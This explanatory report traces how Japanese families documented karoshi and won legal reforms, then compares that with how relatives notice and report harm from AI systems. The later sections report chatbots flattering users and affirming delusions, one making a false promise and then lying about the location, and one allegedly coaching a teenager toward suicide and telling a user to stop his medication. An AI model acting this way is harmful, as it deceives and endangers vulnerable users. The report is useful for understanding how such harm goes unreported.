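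The lawyer uses this evidence to write an opinion explaining how the facts meet the official criteria, then files the claim. Once the Labour Standards Office has made its final decision, the family can use the office's investigation file to negotiate with the employer or sue, which is a good reason to claim compensation first. The central board in Tokyo rarely overturns a decision, according to Yukawa and colleagues, but even a failed appeal to it can be worth making because the family gets the documents from the earlier stages, which they can use in court.

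If the employer still refuses to hand over its records, the family may have to sue to get them. Their lawyer can then send the employer formal questions and ask the court to request documents, order the employer to produce them, commission inquiries or preserve evidence.

### What the method needed

Without the lawyers, the Hiraokas might not have known how to use their calendar, however accurate it was. The lawyers knew which facts the office would look for, told the widow whom to contact, and found the specialist who linked the hours to the heart failure. Legal help was not this good everywhere. A woman in Nagasaki whose husband had been paralysed by a heart attack told Morioka that five lawyers there had asked for 500,000 yen each, plus expenses, and had done little for her in a year.

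Medical experts were also essential, but their conclusions were less certain than the evidence of hours worked, so a family could be right about the hours and wrong about the cause of death. Morioka points out that nobody can know for sure, years later, how a person died, so a court has to choose the most probable account. In the case of a man named Aoki, the first court decided that overwork had not caused his cerebral thrombosis, a clot that forms in an artery of the brain. In the second trial, his lawyers argued that he had died of an embolism, a clot that travels to the brain from somewhere else, and won. The new diagnosis may have been correct, but the lawyers had an obvious reason to prefer it.

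The family also needed someone who could get records out of the company, because their lawyers could only ask for them. Filing a claim involved the Labour Standards Office, and filing a lawsuit involved the court. Chieko Hiraoka had to do a lot of work before involving either, and she could do it only because her husband had left pay receipts, a notebook and an overtime plan at home. In Murata's case, the evidence was in e-mails to a friend.

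Many families must have had nothing like this. Morioka describes how lawyers used the hotline partly to find cases with strong evidence, and invited those callers to discuss it in person. North likewise found that the Osaka lawyers examined cases carefully and took only those they thought would help the movement succeed. This was sensible, as they had limited time and needed to win. But it means that the well-known cases are mostly ones in which good evidence had survived, so they tell us little about how often the method would work for a family that found no such evidence.

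## What the families' reports changed in Japan

Each successful claim brought a pension to one family. The ministry also rewrote the criteria for recognition several times after 1987, which affected all later claims, and in 2014 parliament passed a law on preventing karoshi. Bereaved families and their lawyers contributed to most of these changes. But nearly three-quarters of decisions on stroke and heart disease still go against the claimant.

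### The recognition criteria

For stroke and heart disease, the main change was in how far back the Labour Standards Office would look.

| Date | What the criteria covered from then on |
|---|---|
| February 1961 | Stroke and heart disease: the day of the collapse and the day before |
| October 1987 | Stroke and heart disease: the week before |
| February 1995 | Stroke and heart disease: the month before |
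| September 1999 | Mental illness and suicide, for the first time |
| December 2001 | Stroke and heart disease: the six months before, with overtime thresholds |
| December 2011 | Mental illness and suicide: fuller criteria in place of the 1999 guidelines |
| May 2020 | Mental illness: bullying by a superior as a listed cause |
| September 2021 | Stroke and heart disease: more weight for burdens other than long hours |
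| September 2023 | Mental illness: abuse by customers as a listed cause |

Under the 1961 criteria, a family had to point to a disaster at work just before the collapse. North explains in *How Japanese workers are fighting against karoshi* that lawmakers had machine accidents and falling objects in mind when they created the insurance. A man who had worked double shifts for a year and collapsed after an uneventful day did not qualify. The 1987 revision let the office consider a week of heavy work, and later revisions let it consider tiredness that builds up over months.

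The 2001 criteria also set overtime thresholds, which are listed in a special issue on karoshi from the research institute Rengo Soken (連合総研, 2024). They treat the link between work and illness as growing stronger as overtime rises above about 45 hours a month. They treat it as strong if the worker did about 100 hours of overtime in the month before the collapse, or averaged more than about 80 hours a month over the two to six months before it. According to North, recognition is routine above the 100-hour and 80-hour thresholds. Satoru Hiraoka's time cards show about 117 hours of overtime a month over his last year, so his widow would have had a much easier time under the 2001 criteria.

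With the longer period, one day off in the last week no longer matters much, but a family without company records may have to reconstruct six months of work instead of seven days.

The ministry also changed whom the office compared the worker with. In 1987 the office used colleagues or people in similar jobs. From 2001 it used a healthy person of similar age and experience, or someone with an existing illness who could still do the normal job. An employer could no longer defeat a claim just by showing that the worker already had a weak heart.

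A Supreme Court decision probably pushed the ministry towards the 2001 revision. In July 2000 the court ruled in favour of a man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage while driving for a branch manager of the insurer Tokio Marine. In Yukawa and colleagues' summary, the court found that excessive strain at work had aggravated an underlying disease beyond its natural course. The ministry issued the new criteria 17 months later.

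From April 2027, claimants with some brain, heart and mental illnesses will also have five years instead of two to claim treatment costs and lost earnings, according to 日本時事新聞's *労災の請求書に「2年で時効」の注意書き、来年4月適用へ 脳・心臓・精神・石綿は5年* (2026). The two-year limit will still apply to illnesses that began before April 2027.

### Suicide and the Dentsu ruling

The ministry has had criteria for suicide only since September 1999. Under the present version, an office recognises a mental illness if three conditions hold:

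- the worker has one of the disorders that the criteria cover
- work caused strong psychological stress in roughly the six months before the illness began
- stress outside work, or the worker's own vulnerability, was not the cause

More than about 160 hours of overtime in the month before the illness counts as strong stress without any other evidence. If a worker with a work-related disorder dies by suicide, the office presumes that the disorder had seriously weakened the person's ability to stop themselves. Without this presumption, an employer could argue, as the employer of Emiko Teranishi's husband did, that the worker had simply chosen to die.

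The Dentsu case was a civil suit, separate from the insurance scheme, over a young employee's suicide. It reached the Supreme Court in March 2000. After the court held Dentsu responsible, the company settled with the family for 168 million yen. In North's reading, the ruling established that an employer must consider a worker's health and individual capacity when it assigns work. The Hiraoka suit had ended in a settlement, so it gave later families no such precedent.

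The ministry issued the 1999 criteria six months before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted them. But Yukawa and colleagues write that the ministry drew them up after the Dentsu lawsuit, so the case may have influenced them while it was still in the lower courts.

Judges later had to decide what an employer owed to a worker who kept quiet. In 2008 the Tokyo High Court rejected a claim against a hospital over the suicide of a paediatrician in his forties, partly because he had not talked to anyone around him. The Supreme Court was more favourable to workers in a 2014 case against Toshiba, which involved an employee in her thirties who had developed depression from overwork. It held that her compensation could not be reduced on the grounds that she had not told the company about her mental health. The ruling makes it harder for employers to blame a worker for saying nothing, though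 they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

In December 2015, fifteen years after the first Dentsu ruling, Matsuri Takahashi, a new recruit at the company, killed herself. The Labour Standards Office recognised her death as work-related the following September. A court fined Dentsu 500,000 yen for illegal overtime. Hiroshi Kawahito, the hotline lawyer, writes in 連合総研 that publicity about her death built public support for the 2018 labour reforms, which set legal limits on overtime.

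Those limits allow up to 80 hours of overtime a month on average over several months, and up to 100 in a single month. Teranishi objects that this made the karoshi line legal, and the figures are nearly the same as those in the recognition criteria. But even a high limit was an improvement on the earlier overtime agreements, which had so little force that workers called them "blue sky" agreements, as North noted in 1999.

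### The families' association and the 2014 Act

Relatives who had called the hotline began to set up local groups, and on 22 November 1991 these groups joined to form a national association of karoshi families. Its members wanted to win recognition for their own dead and to prevent further deaths. They petitioned the ministry, published two collections of their stories, and helped new members through the claims process. In Osaka, Chieko Hiraoka showed newcomers how to file, approach doctors for written opinions, and collect signatures.

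North, who took part in the Osaka group in the 1990s, found that members mainly wanted support for their own cases and resented organisers who used them for wider political causes. Hiraoka herself left the group in 1996. Teranishi describes a more harmonious movement, but she writes as its leader.

The lawyers began the campaign for a law in September 2008, when their national body passed a resolution calling for one. The families began lobbying members of parliament the following year. In November 2011 families, lawyers and academics formed a committee to run the campaign. It collected about 550,000 signatures, and 143 local assemblies adopted statements in favour.

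In April 2013 families went to Geneva and asked the United Nations committee on economic, social and cultural rights for help. In May the committee recommended that Japan do more to prevent long working hours. Parliament passed the law unanimously on 20 June 2014.

Article 10 of the Act, as reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, requires national and local government to provide opportunities for consultation both to people at risk of karoshi and to their relatives. The law therefore provides for a wife who is worried about her husband, even if he is unwilling to ask for help. Articles 12 and 13 set up a council of up to 20 members, including people who have had a work-related illness, their families and representatives of the bereaved, as well as workers, employers and experts. The minister must hear the council's views before drafting the government's prevention plan.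 Teranishi's association has taken part since the council's first meeting in December 2014.

The ministry has set up services related to the Act. One is a free telephone line on working conditions, open on weekday evenings and at weekends, when the Karoshi Hotline is usually closed. Another, started in fiscal 2022, offers online counselling to children who have lost a parent to karoshi.

But the Act sets no limit on hours and no penalty for employers, who need only "endeavour" to cooperate. It mostly requires the government to study the problem, publicise it, offer advice and support private groups. North called the law tentative, though symbolically important in a country that rarely questions the authority of private employers.

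The movement also failed to get the names of companies where karoshi had occurred. Campaigners sued for the names in 2009 and won in the Osaka District Court, but lost on appeal because the High Court thought publicity could unfairly damage the companies' reputations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013. The ministry now names some companies that break the overtime rules at several workplaces, which is a narrower group.

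### Claims and recognition since 1995

The figures for 1995 come from North, and those for fiscal 2010 and 2024 from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *2025 White Paper on Measures to Prevent Karoshi, etc.* (2025). The ministry has also published figures on stroke and heart disease for fiscal 2025, and 春夏冬 gives the number of mental illness claims for that year.

| | 1995 | 2010 | 2024 | 2025 |
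|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke and heart disease: claims | just over 500 | 802 | 1,030 | 1,254 |
| of which deaths | not given | 270 | 255 | 303 |
| Stroke and heart disease: recognised | 76 | 285 | 241 | 217 |
| of which deaths | not given | 113 | 67 | 67 |
| Mental illness: claims | not given | 1,181 | 3,780 | 4,958 |
| of which suicides and attempts | not given | 171 | 202 | not given |
| Mental illness: recognised | not given | 308 | 1,055 | not given |
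| of which suicides and attempts | not given | 65 | 88 | not given |

In May 2026 the ministry corrected its fiscal 2024 total for recognised mental illness upward by one case, to 1,058. This total includes people with more than one employer.

Claimants' chances of recognition improved after 1995 and then got worse. For stroke and heart disease, recognised cases equalled 15% of new claims in 1995, 36% in 2010, 23% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These figures exaggerate the recent fall, because claims jumped in 2025 and the offices had not decided all of them by the end of the year. But the ministry's rate, which divides recognised cases by all decisions that year, also fell, from 38.1% in 2022 to 26.8% in 2025. Looser criteria may have encouraged people with weaker cases to claim.

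Another possible reason, according to Kawahito, is that the offices now leave out much of the time people spend working. He blames a 2021 ministry notice on how to count hours. In one case, a salesman drove for five hours from the Tokyo area to see customers, and the office counted only the time he spent in meetings. The same problem arises with work at home and night duty in hospitals. If Kawahito is right, this hurts relatives in particular, because it weakens their evidence of when the worker left home and returned.

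The offices recognise only a very small share of karoshi deaths. The exact share depends on the total, which lawyers once estimated at 10,000 a year. That estimate looks too high for today. In fiscal 2020 the ministry counted 26,594 deaths from stroke, heart disease and related conditions among people in work, 73% of them aged 60 or older. Overwork would have to cause more than a third of these deaths to reach 10,000. But even if the true number were only 1,000, the 67 deaths that the offices recognised in 2025 would be less than 7% of it.

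The gap is also large for suicide. Kawahito notes that for more than twenty years, police records have listed problems at work as a cause or motive in around 2,000 suicides a year, but only about 200 families file claims each year. Police list work even when it was one motive among several, so many of the families who didn't file might not have won. He attributes the low number partly to employers who discourage claims, to stigma, and to the time and difficulty of filing. Doctors rarely note overwork on medical records or death certificates, so those documents can't make up for the missing claims.

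Japanese police now use relatives' accounts in their suicide statistics. Until 2021, they recorded a motive only if they had a note or similar evidence. Since 2022 they have also accepted what families tell them, and they recorded 2,968 suicides with a work-related motive in 2022 and 2,875 in 2023. The police also began to allow four motives per person instead of three, so relatives' testimony may not explain the whole increase from before 2022.

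Mental illness claims have more than quadrupled since 2010, but claims for suicide have risen only slightly, so most of the growth comes from people who are still alive. Women now file more of these claims than men. The latest white paper cites more older workers and more trouble with bosses. People may also be quicker to claim now that the criteria mention harassment, so the rise does not prove that workplaces have got that much worse.

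Recognised cases have not risen as fast as claims. In Tokyo, mental illness claims rose by 46.9% in fiscal 2025 and recognised cases by only 4.2%, according to the ministry's regional bureau. In Hyogo, which includes Kobe, there were 222 claims and 29 recognised cases. *兵庫県内、精神障害の労災請求200件超に増加 認定率は16.6％、東京など10都道府県で最低に 2025年度* (若林, 2026) reports that some people in Hyogo give up before filing a claim.

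### How much of this the hotline caused

The hotline opened six months after the 1987 revision, so it cannot have caused that one, but it probably contributed to the later ones through the courts. When the ministry rejected a claim, families and their lawyers often won in court, and North thinks the accumulated rulings led the ministry to relax its criteria. He was close to the movement, but his explanation is plausible, since a ministry has good reason to change its criteria when courts keep overturning decisions based on them. It is hard to say how many of the decisive lawsuits began with a call to the hotline.

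The families' effect on the 2014 Act is easier to trace. Teranishi writes that the first national phone-in in 1988 revealed families who had had nobody to turn to, and that these families went on to found the local groups. The government's 2024 prevention plan describes a quarter of a century of activity by bereaved families as the driving force behind the Act. The families had been lobbying for years before the law passed, which supports this account, although official documents tend to be generous to the bereaved.

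The families had gone to Geneva to ask for the United Nations recommendation, so it was not really a separate cause. How much it added is uncertain. Teranishi says that members of parliament agreed to form a cross-party group after hearing about the recommendation, but Yukawa and colleagues date the group to June 2012, almost a year before it was issued. If the earlier date is right, the campaign already had political support by then.

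The press also mattered. The Chicago Tribune put the Hiraoka case on its front page in November 1988, six months before the Labour Standards Office decided it. Journalists needed families willing to talk, and the hotline's lawyers knew where to find them. Unions contributed less, although dock, chemical and metal workers' unions backed Hiraoka's widow during her lawsuit. North also credits new medical research on stress and heart disease, without which sympathetic judges would have had little evidence to rely on.

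The hotline's link to the fall in working hours is weaker than its link to the other changes. Among employees who work at least 40 hours a week, the share working 60 or more fell from about 18% in the early 2000s to 8.0% in 2024. The growth of part-time work cannot explain this fall, because the figure excludes part-timers. A weak economy and the 2018 reforms probably contributed, and the families' publicity may have helped. Recognised karoshi deaths from stroke and heart disease also fell, from 160 in 2002 to 54 in 2022, which may reflect a real improvement.

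The government can also loosen its supervision of working hours without changing the recognition criteria. Labour inspectors used to press all companies to keep overtime within 45 hours a month, the level above which the criteria treat the risk as rising. On 1 September 2026 they stopped pressing companies whose agreements legally allow more, up to just under 100 hours, according to *過勞死陰影再起！日本放寬月加班100小時內今上路 工作狂首相＋進化版社畜引熱議* (吳, 2026).

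## Why people harmed by AI systems may not report it

Many of the Japanese workers who never called the hotline had died, and others were afraid of losing their jobs. Someone harmed while using a chatbot at home has no employer to fear, but may still not report it. Some people harmed by AI systems cannot report it because they have died, are small children, or are acutely ill in hospital. Others could report it but do not, because they trust the chatbot more than their family, are ashamed, do not think they were harmed, or do not know that an automated system decided their case.

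### What users and relatives each describe

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compared reports of harm to mental health from chatbot users with reports from people close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the 185 reports through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

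Family members and partners wrote at least 70 of the reports, or 38%, whereas relatives made 69% of the calls to the Karoshi Hotline up to 1999. Chatbot users may be more willing to report harm themselves than Japanese workers were, but the two groups are not very comparable because many of the hotline's calls were about a death and only four of these reports were.

| Feature described | Reports by users | Reports by others |
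|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Symptoms still going on | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Use of the chatbot for emotional support or mental health | 30.5% | 5.6% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Encouragement of harm by the chatbot | 21.1% | 1.1% |

People who have lost insight no longer recognise that they are ill or that their beliefs are false, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about harm. This probably explains part of the gap. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may write about the more severe or conspicuous cases. The form for relatives asked directly about isolation, which may also have raised the figure for isolation.

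Relatives rarely mentioned why the person had turned to the chatbot or what it had encouraged them to do. This is what one would expect if relatives mostly see the results of a conversation and not the conversation itself. However, the users and the relatives were describing different people, and nobody verified their accounts, so the table cannot show how much a relative would miss about the same person.

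### People who cannot report

When a person has died, only someone else can complain that an AI system harmed them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Coda Story, they alleged that the chatbot had acted as his "suicide coach". Over six months, he had come to rely on it for reassurance and advice.

A small child would struggle to recognise that a chatbot had done harm, so a parent would have to report it. Teenagers can report harm themselves. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 13 reports about people under 18 came from the young people themselves. Teenagers may be better than their parents at finding online forms, but it may also be that many of the parents did not know about the harm.

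People who are too ill to report harm can often report it later. In the same sample, 39 reports described a hospital admission, and at least 16 of the admissions were involuntary. The patients wrote 19 of the 39 reports, presumably after they had recovered sufficiently. A relative could have reported sooner. By the time someone is in hospital, the family can see that something is badly wrong, though they may not know that a chatbot was involved.

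### People who trust the chatbot more than their family

A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow as the chatbot affirms them. The Stanford-led study *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) interviewed people who said they had been through one. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers began in November 2025 and recruited from an online community of people with this experience. They had fifteen participants by April 2026, but their published findings cover only the first nine.

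The participants often started with practical tasks, such as creative work, and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on subjects like quantum physics and cryptography. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some came to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Several believed it was sentient. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or tried to patent them. The disruption to their lives included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

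People around the users did notice. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster on the same interviews, lists rejecting concerns from other people, including family members, as one way users became insulated from reality. It doesn't say how many of the nine participants rejected such concerns. One participant tried to get help analysing the spiral from the same chatbot that had caused it.

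Satoru Hiraoka also ignored his family when they urged him to rest, but he did not dispute that he was working long hours. A user in a delusional spiral may dispute everything the family says, so a wife who reports the chatbot may be contradicting her husband, who insists that he is well and has made a great discovery.

Nine people are too few to show how common this is, and all of them had already concluded that something had gone wrong. People who still believe the chatbot would not join such a community, and they are probably even less likely to report harm than the people in the study. Some users stay attached to the chatbot even after they begin to doubt it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), one such user complained to the chatbot that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

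### People who see no harm

Micky Small, a writer in the Los Angeles area, believed ChatGPT when it promised she would meet her soulmate on 27 April at a bench overlooking the sea. According to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she went to look at the spot beforehand and could not find the bench. ChatGPT then told her it had got the location slightly wrong and named a beach a mile up the road.

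So she had checked one of its claims, found it false and still trusted it. She went to the beach for the meeting one evening in 2025, and nobody came, as she told CBS News in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. Until then she had been looking forward to it and had nothing to complain about. She later shared her transcripts with journalists.

Because the promise came with a date, Small could tell it was false without a relative's help. Someone who believes they have found a new theory of physics may wait much longer for such clear evidence that they are wrong.

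### Sophie Rottenberg

Shame can also keep people silent, even when they know they are seriously ill. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, left her job in Washington in 2024 and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, that autumn. She complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents attributed to her search for a new job. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in early February 2025.

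A ChatGPT user's parents, therapist and best friend did not know that she was suicidal, according to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She had told the chatbot, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that she also told it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. ChatGPT still advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number, but nobody else learned what she had said.

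After Rottenberg's death, her mother, Laura Reiley, searched her text messages, journals and search history for an explanation. According to RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, the chat log came to light about six months after the death, when Rottenberg's best friend asked to look at her laptop. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Reiley now thinks her daughter, who had always been successful, was deeply ashamed of falling apart.

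Rottenberg's parents were better placed to notice than most relatives would be. She lived with them, and they had helped her find a therapist and doctors. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. They knew she was ill, but not how ill. In the mornings Reiley could tell that her daughter had been on her phone for a while, but it did not occur to her that Rottenberg was spending hours talking to a chatbot. A glance at the screen might not have worried her either, because Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes, job applications and names for a puppy.

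A 16-hour shift like Hiraoka's is much easier to notice than a conversation with a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, which looks much like texting a friend. So relatives are likely to be weaker witnesses to this kind of harm than the Japanese wives were to overwork, at least while it is happening. Afterwards, they may have much better evidence. Hiraoka's family had to piece together his hours, whereas Rottenberg's conversations were all on her laptop. But her family found them only because a friend happened to look.

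Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have revealed more to the people around her and might still be alive. This is plausible, but there is no way to know. People also hide suicidal thoughts for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. A post about Rottenberg's death on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025) describes a note its writer once wrote to assure family members that they could not have noticed anything, because the secrecy was deliberate.

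In May 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that might have alerted someone. The user names a person, who must agree to take part. If the software detects talk of suicide or self-harm, a small team reviews the conversation and may send that person a short warning that includes none of the chat. This could tell a relative something they would never learn by watching. But a user can avoid it by not naming anyone or by switching to another account. Rottenberg had asked for privacy, so she might well not have turned it on.

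The death of Reiley's daughter is now in the AI Incident Database, which links to press coverage such as The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025). Reiley is a journalist and had written about her daughter in the New York Times. A family that found a similar chat log but did not know how to publicise it might have left no public record.

### People who do not know that a system decided their case

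Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt, a simple automated system rather than a learned model, to demand money back from people who had received welfare payments. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the system divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the system raised a debt.

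This averaging went wrong whenever someone's income varied. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The system would count A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits, when the student had earned nothing, and could demand repayment even if the student had reported everything correctly.

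An Australian government analysis in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by Robodebt's method differed from a manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The letters sent to people did not explain the basis of the debt, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could not easily tell if the debt was wrong. People who think they owe the government money have no reason to report that a system has harmed them.

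Rhys Cauzzo, 28, died by suicide in January 2017 after receiving several debt notices. His mother, Jennifer Miller, had learned of a debt in mid-2016. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Anguished mum tells how robodebt let down her late son* reports her evidence that he had phoned her about the debts, distraught, and told her he felt suicidal. But he had not let her know how much pressure he was under, and the family knew nothing about Robodebt. She was aware of his distress months before he died, but she did not know that a faulty calculation had contributed to it.

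Kath Madgwick had almost no warning before her son Jarrad, 22, died. He learned of his debt while applying for benefits and died about two and a half hours later. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten doorstop interview in Brisbane*, she recalled that they had been at the beach the day before and that everything had seemed normal, although he was having a hard time. Riotact reported that she worked out how the scheme operated only by following the hearings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry.

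Both mothers spent years pressing for answers. In 2020 a senator read their letters to a Senate committee. SBS's *Mothers whose sons took their lives after robodebts detail anguish* reports that the mothers acknowledged their sons' existing difficulties but argued that the debts had contributed to the deaths. A month earlier, the head of the Department of Social Services had told senators the department did not accept that anyone had died over the scheme.

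The government had received such warnings much earlier. By July 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had identified the scheme as a factor, according to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. Tudge wrote to Miller that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", in a letter the Royal Commission later found misleading. He had the power to order a comprehensive review but did not, and the scheme ran for more than two more years, until legal challenges, including a class action, ended it.

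The inquiry identified at least three suicides and was confident there had been others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government websites state when automated systems make decisions and explain in plain language how they work. It also recommended that affected people have a clear way to seek a review and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. These changes would help relatives too, since a mother who knows that a formula produced her child's debt can ask someone to check it.

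Even so, Robodebt was relatively easy to check. Once people knew about the division by 26, they could find the error with payslips and a calculator. A learned model may have no simple formula like this, so a family could know that a system made the decision but be unable to tell whether the decision was wrong.

### What relatives can see, and when

In the table below, "in time" means before the worst of the harm happens. The row on small children is based on judgement, because the cases above involve teenagers and adults.

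| Type of harm | Can the affected person report it? | What does a relative see? | Does the relative see it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after confiding in a chatbot | Only before death, and shame may prevent it | Poor sleep, anxiety, time on the phone | They may see the illness but miss the danger, and find the chat log months later |
| Delusional spiral | Yes, but often only once they stop believing the chatbot | Isolation, lost sleep, strange new beliefs | Often, but the user may reject their concern |
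| Breakdown leading to hospital | Not while acutely ill, but many can later | The breakdown, though perhaps not the chatbot's part in it | Sometimes, but often only when the crisis comes |
| False promises from a chatbot | Yes, once the promise fails | Perhaps nothing, if the user keeps it private | Only if the user talks about it |
| Harm to a teenager | Yes, while alive and well enough | Perhaps little, if the phone is private | Often not |
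| Harm to a small child | No | Changes in behaviour, and the conversation if a parent checks the device | Only if a parent is paying close attention |
| Wrong automated decision | Yes, if they know that a system made it and that it is wrong | A letter, a debt, distress | Sometimes the distress, but rarely the error behind it |

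## Where a relative can report harm from an AI system today

Suppose a man in the United States has almost stopped sleeping. He spends his nights talking to a chatbot, believes it is conscious, and tells his wife he has never felt better. She has read a few messages over his shoulder but does not have his password.

A woman whose husband has been harmed by a chatbot could tell a support group, a lawyer, several government offices or the company that runs the chatbot. Most of them would accept her account, but only the support group is likely to reply quickly with practical help. The offices that could force the company to open its records do not have to act on her report. None of these is an emergency service, so if her husband seemed to be in danger, she would need to contact a doctor or the police first.

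### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a young business owner in Quebec, was in a similar position in early 2025. His uncle, an accountant in his fifties, had created an AI companion called AlisS, which he believed could love him, and had cut off most of the family. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, Brisson's mother eventually called the police, who took the uncle to a psychiatric hospital, where he kept talking to AlisS.

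Brisson found little help for families. He looked on Reddit for people with similar experiences and asked them to fill in a Google form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and got around ten replies, he recalls in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Six of the ten replies involved a death or a hospital stay.

The form grew into the Human Line Project. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Most were about ChatGPT, and men outnumbered women. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone looking for therapy, so a wife may have had no reason to worry when her husband started using the chatbot.

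A relative can submit a story, and relatives and friends submitted nearly half of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. About a fifth of those reports mentioned a hospital admission, and very few mentioned a death. The rate of hospital admissions was far higher in Brisson's first ten replies, probably because he had sought out people who had already posted about a crisis.

The project does little to check the stories, as far as anyone has described. It vets people who want to join its support group, but according to The Hustle, it began doing so because defenders of AI had disrupted early meetings. The vetting keeps out troublemakers but does not establish whether someone was really in hospital. Chat logs are better evidence, and many contributors have supplied them, but the wife in this example has none to send. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have analysed nearly 400,000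 messages from 19 people, partly with the project's help.

She would get company and advice. Members are online at all hours on the chat platform Discord, and the group holds video meetings four times a week for people who have had delusions and for their families. Reports of the group's size range from about 200 to about 400 members, probably because it was growing. The members who help newcomers use a method from the treatment of other kinds of psychosis, which is to listen, empathise, find something to agree on and work together from there. A wife who has been arguing with her husband about whether the chatbot is conscious might find this method useful.

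Moderators and members told Futurism's *Reality Check* that the group has helped several users avoid a breakdown when they were close to one. It does not always succeed. One of the founders, who goes by Dex, joined after his wife came to believe she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He hoped other members could help him reach her, but he told Michigan Public that he had given up that hope. Their marriage has ended.

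The project has no power over providers, but researchers and regulators use its stories, and it can introduce a family to a lawyer. Its future is uncertain. Brisson has paid for it himself and told The Hustle that he could continue for about another year and a half.

### Lawyers who take families' cases

The nearest equivalent to the Japanese hotline lawyers is Tech Justice Law, a small American organisation run by the lawyer Meetali Jain. Megan Garcia contacted her in May 2024 after her son Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself. He had fallen in love with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. Jain later filed the first wrongful-death suits against generative AI companies. She estimates that about 250 people have since contacted her organisation about harm from chatbots (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *Social media on steroids*, 2026).

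Men make up roughly 80% of those who have asked Jain for help. If this figure counts the people who contacted her, it differs strikingly from the Karoshi Hotline, where nearly half of the callers were wives. But she may have meant the people who were harmed, in which case many of those who contacted her could still have been wives and mothers.

Relatives matter in Jain's cases. Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, came to believe he had found a way to bend time. When he doubted it, ChatGPT told him he had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein. He was hospitalized against his will more than once, and Jain thinks he is alive only because his mother persisted in getting him care.

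Some of Jain's clients came to her through Brisson, whom she met in 2025. She then filed a group of suits against OpenAI. One plaintiff was Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario who had believed that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He now works for the Human Line Project. The Osaka lawyers found cases in a similar way, through their hotline.

A lawyer would want to know what happened, when, which chatbot was involved, and what evidence the family has. The wife can describe what happened, but she probably cannot sue over it. Under American law, an injured adult normally sues in his own name, and her husband thinks he is fine. She could sue if he died, or on his behalf if a court made her his guardian. Many states also let a spouse claim for the loss of a partner's companionship, though usually alongside the partner's own claim. Japanese wives faced a similar limit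 on compensation claims.

If someone sues, a court can order the provider to hand over records, which the hotline's lawyers could not force an employer to do by letter. Such a suit can get past early objections. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the argument that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The parties settled in January 2026 without saying what, if anything, the companies would pay. Character.AI says it has settled all the suits that families brought against it over injuries to minors.

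The settlements may have been good for the families, but they leave other relatives with less to rely on, because the cases ended without a trial or a court ruling on whether the chatbot had caused a death.

Private plaintiffs keep filing new suits, including five complaints against OpenAI in a single week of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Some families would rather not go to court. Sophie Rottenberg's parents decided against a lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), and her mother campaigns for changes in the industry instead.

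### Consumer complaints to the FTC

In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Her son was having a delusional breakdown, and she reported that the chatbot was telling him not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She wanted help stopping it, and had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find its phone number. Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* published her complaint after a public-records request.

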